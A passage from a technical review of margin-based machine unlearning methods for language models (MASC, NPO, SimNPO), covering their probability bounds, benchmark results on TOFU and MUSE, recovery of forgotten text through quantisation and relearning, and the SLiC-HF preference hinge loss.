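Increasing the number of alternatives k makes the sum larger and m smaller, even if the model has not changed. The overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones fell to 0.30 with k = 10 but only to 0.64 with k = 1,000, and utility was almost the same. Di Gennaro and colleagues therefore used 10 alternatives or fewer.

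### What the bound guarantees

The probability that a model produces a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that at least a share 1 − α of the T positions in a text meet the condition with β = 1. At each of these, the token's probability among the alternatives is at most ρ. Its probability in the full vocabulary is no higher, because the other tokens can only take probability away. At the remaining positions, the probability is at most 1. The probability of the whole text is therefore at most

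ρ^⌈(1 − α)T⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For ρ = 0.1, 20 tokens and 80 per cent of positions under control, the exponent is 16 and the bound is 10⁻¹⁶.

The experiments used much looser settings. The table applies the bound to a text of 20 tokens. MUSE News is a benchmark built from BBC articles, and MUSE Books is built from the Harry Potter novels. The News setting has β = 5, for which Di Gennaro and colleagues give an adjusted formula.

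| Setting | ρ | α | Controlled positions | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| TOFU | 0.7 | 0.475 | 11 | 0.02 |
| MUSE News | 0.7 | 0.55 | 9 | 0.004 |
| MUSE Books | 0.5 | 0.1 | 18 | 0.000004 |

Even these bounds hold only for a text that itself meets the condition, but the stopping rule uses an average over a small sample. With α = 0.475, training could stop even if four of ten sampled texts broke the condition at every position, as long as the other six broke it at only one position in eight.

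The bound also assumes that the model samples each token according to its probability, but many applications use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. If every token of a 20-token text has a probability of 0.6 and ten alternatives share the rest, the text meets the condition for ρ = 0.7. Random sampling would produce it about once in 27,000 attempts, and greedy decoding every time. To guarantee that the forgotten token is no longer the first choice, ρ must be below 1/(k + 1), or 0.091 for ten alternatives. A hinge on the runner-up alone gives this guarantee as soon as the forgotten token's margin is negative.

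The bound covers only exact reproduction. A model that no longer writes "The author's name is Hina Ameen" might still write "She is called Hina Ameen", and Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover such paraphrases.

Treating all positions alike makes the problem worse, because the answer is often contained in only a few tokens. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sentence of about a dozen words in which only the last two, "Love Inspired", answer the question. They found that models tend to predict function words like "the" with more confidence than informative words. A rule that counts positions could therefore direct much of the training at words that reveal nothing. Their method gives more weight to positions where the model is less confident.

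### Forgetting, retention and runtime

The measured results are better than the bounds suggest. The table shows results for Llama-2 7B after it was trained to forget 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. Overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the forgotten answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order.

| Model | Overlap | Probability of the forgotten answers | Utility | Seconds |
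|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.628 | – |
| Trained without the forget set | 0.399 | 0.148 | 0.613 | – |
| NPO | 0.634 | 0.334 | 0.533 | 856 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.638 | 0.287 | 0.516 | 983 |
| SimNPO | 0.651 | 0.503 | 0.596 | 542 |
| MASC | 0.371 | 0.328 | 0.666 | 88 |

Of the methods in the table, MASC came closest to the retrained model on overlap, had the highest utility and was about six times as fast as SimNPO. Gradient difference, which is not in the table, came closer on overlap, at 0.402, but its utility was only 0.561 and it took 907 seconds. Some of MASC's speed comes from using adapters, but it took only 141 seconds when updating all the weights. MASC's forgetting varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for overlap, compared with about 0.02 or less for NPO and SimNPO.

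The NPO baseline may be weaker than it needs to be. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. Di Gennaro and colleagues report values of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for NPO and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for MASC, so both fail. Koh and colleagues also ran NPO on Llama-2 7B with 10 per cent of the authors in the forget set, and reached about 0.47 with a utility loss of 6 per cent instead of 15. They chose each method's settings by its test results, a resource-intensive step that MASC is meant to avoid.

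The MUSE results are more mixed. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model continues a forgotten passage, and the knowledge scores come from questions about the content. All scores are out of 100.

| Data | Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Before unlearning | 57.3 | 66.5 | 54.9 | – |
| News | Trained without the forget set | 20.3 | 32.6 | 55.3 | – |
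| News | NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 228 |
| News | NPO with a retain term | 6.3 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 4,063 |
| News | SimNPO | 8.0 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 1,878 |
| News | MASC | 1.1 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 139 |
| Books | Before unlearning | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 | – |
| Books | Trained without the forget set | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 | – |
| Books | NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 355 |
| Books | NPO with a retain term | 0.0 | 23.3 | 67.7 | 2,570 |
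| Books | SimNPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 2,648 |
| Books | MASC | 0.9 | 30.9 | 65.3 | 65 |

On Books, MASC nearly matched NPO with a retain term in about one-fortieth of the runtime, but on News it removed more than half of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe its retained utility on News as "sometimes slightly lower", which is too generous for a score of 23.1 against 44.4.

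The settings may explain part of the difference. The gradient on a forgotten token's logit is λβ/η, which is 0.2 for TOFU, 0.1 for Books and 5 for News. If the retain term had the same weight each time, the forgetting gradient was 25 to 50 times stronger on News than on the other two. Such settings must still be chosen even with the stopping rule, and the runtimes do not include the time this takes.

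MASC's advantage was clearer after the finished models were compressed to four bits per weight. This rounding can bring forgotten text back. On Books, verbatim recall rose from 0 to 71.3 for SimNPO and from 0 to 49.2 for NPO with a retain term, but stayed at 0.9 for MASC. On News, it rose to 37.6 for SimNPO, 39.4 for NPO with a retain term and 5.8 for MASC.

When unlearning promotes plausible alternatives, the model tends to replace a forgotten fact with a fluent falsehood, a drawback that these scores do not measure. When asked for the name of an invented author, the model unlearned with MASC gave another invented name, which is harmless. But one of the News examples was a question about how a real woman had died. The correct answer was that she had drowned after falling into cold water, but the model answered that she had taken her own life. For personal data, a refusal or an uncertain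 answer may be much safer than the next most likely token.

### Relearning from a few examples

A model that no longer produces a text may still relearn it quickly. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on twenty examples from TOFU's forget set, then asked them about other forgotten examples. The fine-tuning brought back a substantial part of the forgotten answers for all 14 unlearning methods they tested.

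They traced the problem to the correct token's margin, which they measured in log-probabilities. This gives the same number as the related logit margin, for which they cited Carlini and Wagner. Across the 14 methods and three model sizes, the unlearned model's margin stayed above that of a model trained without the forget set in 41 of 42 cases. The exception was a gradient-difference model whose general abilities had collapsed. Models relearned more easily when the method had stopped at a higher margin.

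Part of their explanation concerns losses whose gradient vanishes as the forgotten token becomes unlikely. The retain term then stops the margin from falling further. The Inverted Hinge Loss has this property because its gradient on the forgotten token is at most twice that token's probability. MASC also has it, since its gradient becomes exactly zero. The flat region that protects the rest of the model may therefore also leave the model easy to retrain, though Di Gennaro and colleagues did not test relearning.

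Yin and colleagues' remedy is another margin hinge, but with a separate threshold for each token:

(1/s) · softplus( s · (m − m_ref) ).

Here m is the unlearned model's margin, m_ref is the margin of the model trained without the forget set, and s sets how sharp the corner is. They added this term, and a penalty on changes in behaviour on unrelated instructions, to models already trained with other unlearning methods. This reduced average overlap with the forgotten answers after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18. A variant that needs no retrained model gave comparable gains.

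The main drawback was lower utility on the retain set. The term also overshot its target, because softplus never becomes completely flat. In the smallest model, the margin ended up 30.8 below the reference on average. A model that avoids the true answer this strongly behaves differently from one that never saw the answer, and an outsider might detect what it was made to forget.

### A hinge between two whole responses

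Preference tuning can use a hinge with a simpler comparison. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people had preferred. In the form that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, the loss is

max(0, δ − ln P(preferred) + ln P(rejected)) + λ · cross-entropy on a reference response.

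P is the probability of a whole response, and δ is the threshold. If the preferred response has a log-probability of −20.0, the rejected one has −19.5, and δ = 1, the hinge is 1.5. The hinge reaches zero once the preferred response is at least e (about 2.7) times as likely as the rejected one.

Like the Carlini-Wagner loss, this hinge has a truly flat region, but it takes no maximum over competitors because it compares the preferred response only with the rejected one in the data. A zero loss therefore does not mean that the model will produce the preferred response, since a third response could be more likely than both. The hinge can also reach zero while both responses become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster. The cross-entropy term counteracts this by keeping the reference response likely.

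The loss comes from sequence likelihood calibration, an earlier method, not from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Zhao and colleagues found that the method significantly improved on ordinary fine-tuning at summarising online posts. It was also competitive with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but was simpler to implement and needed less computation.
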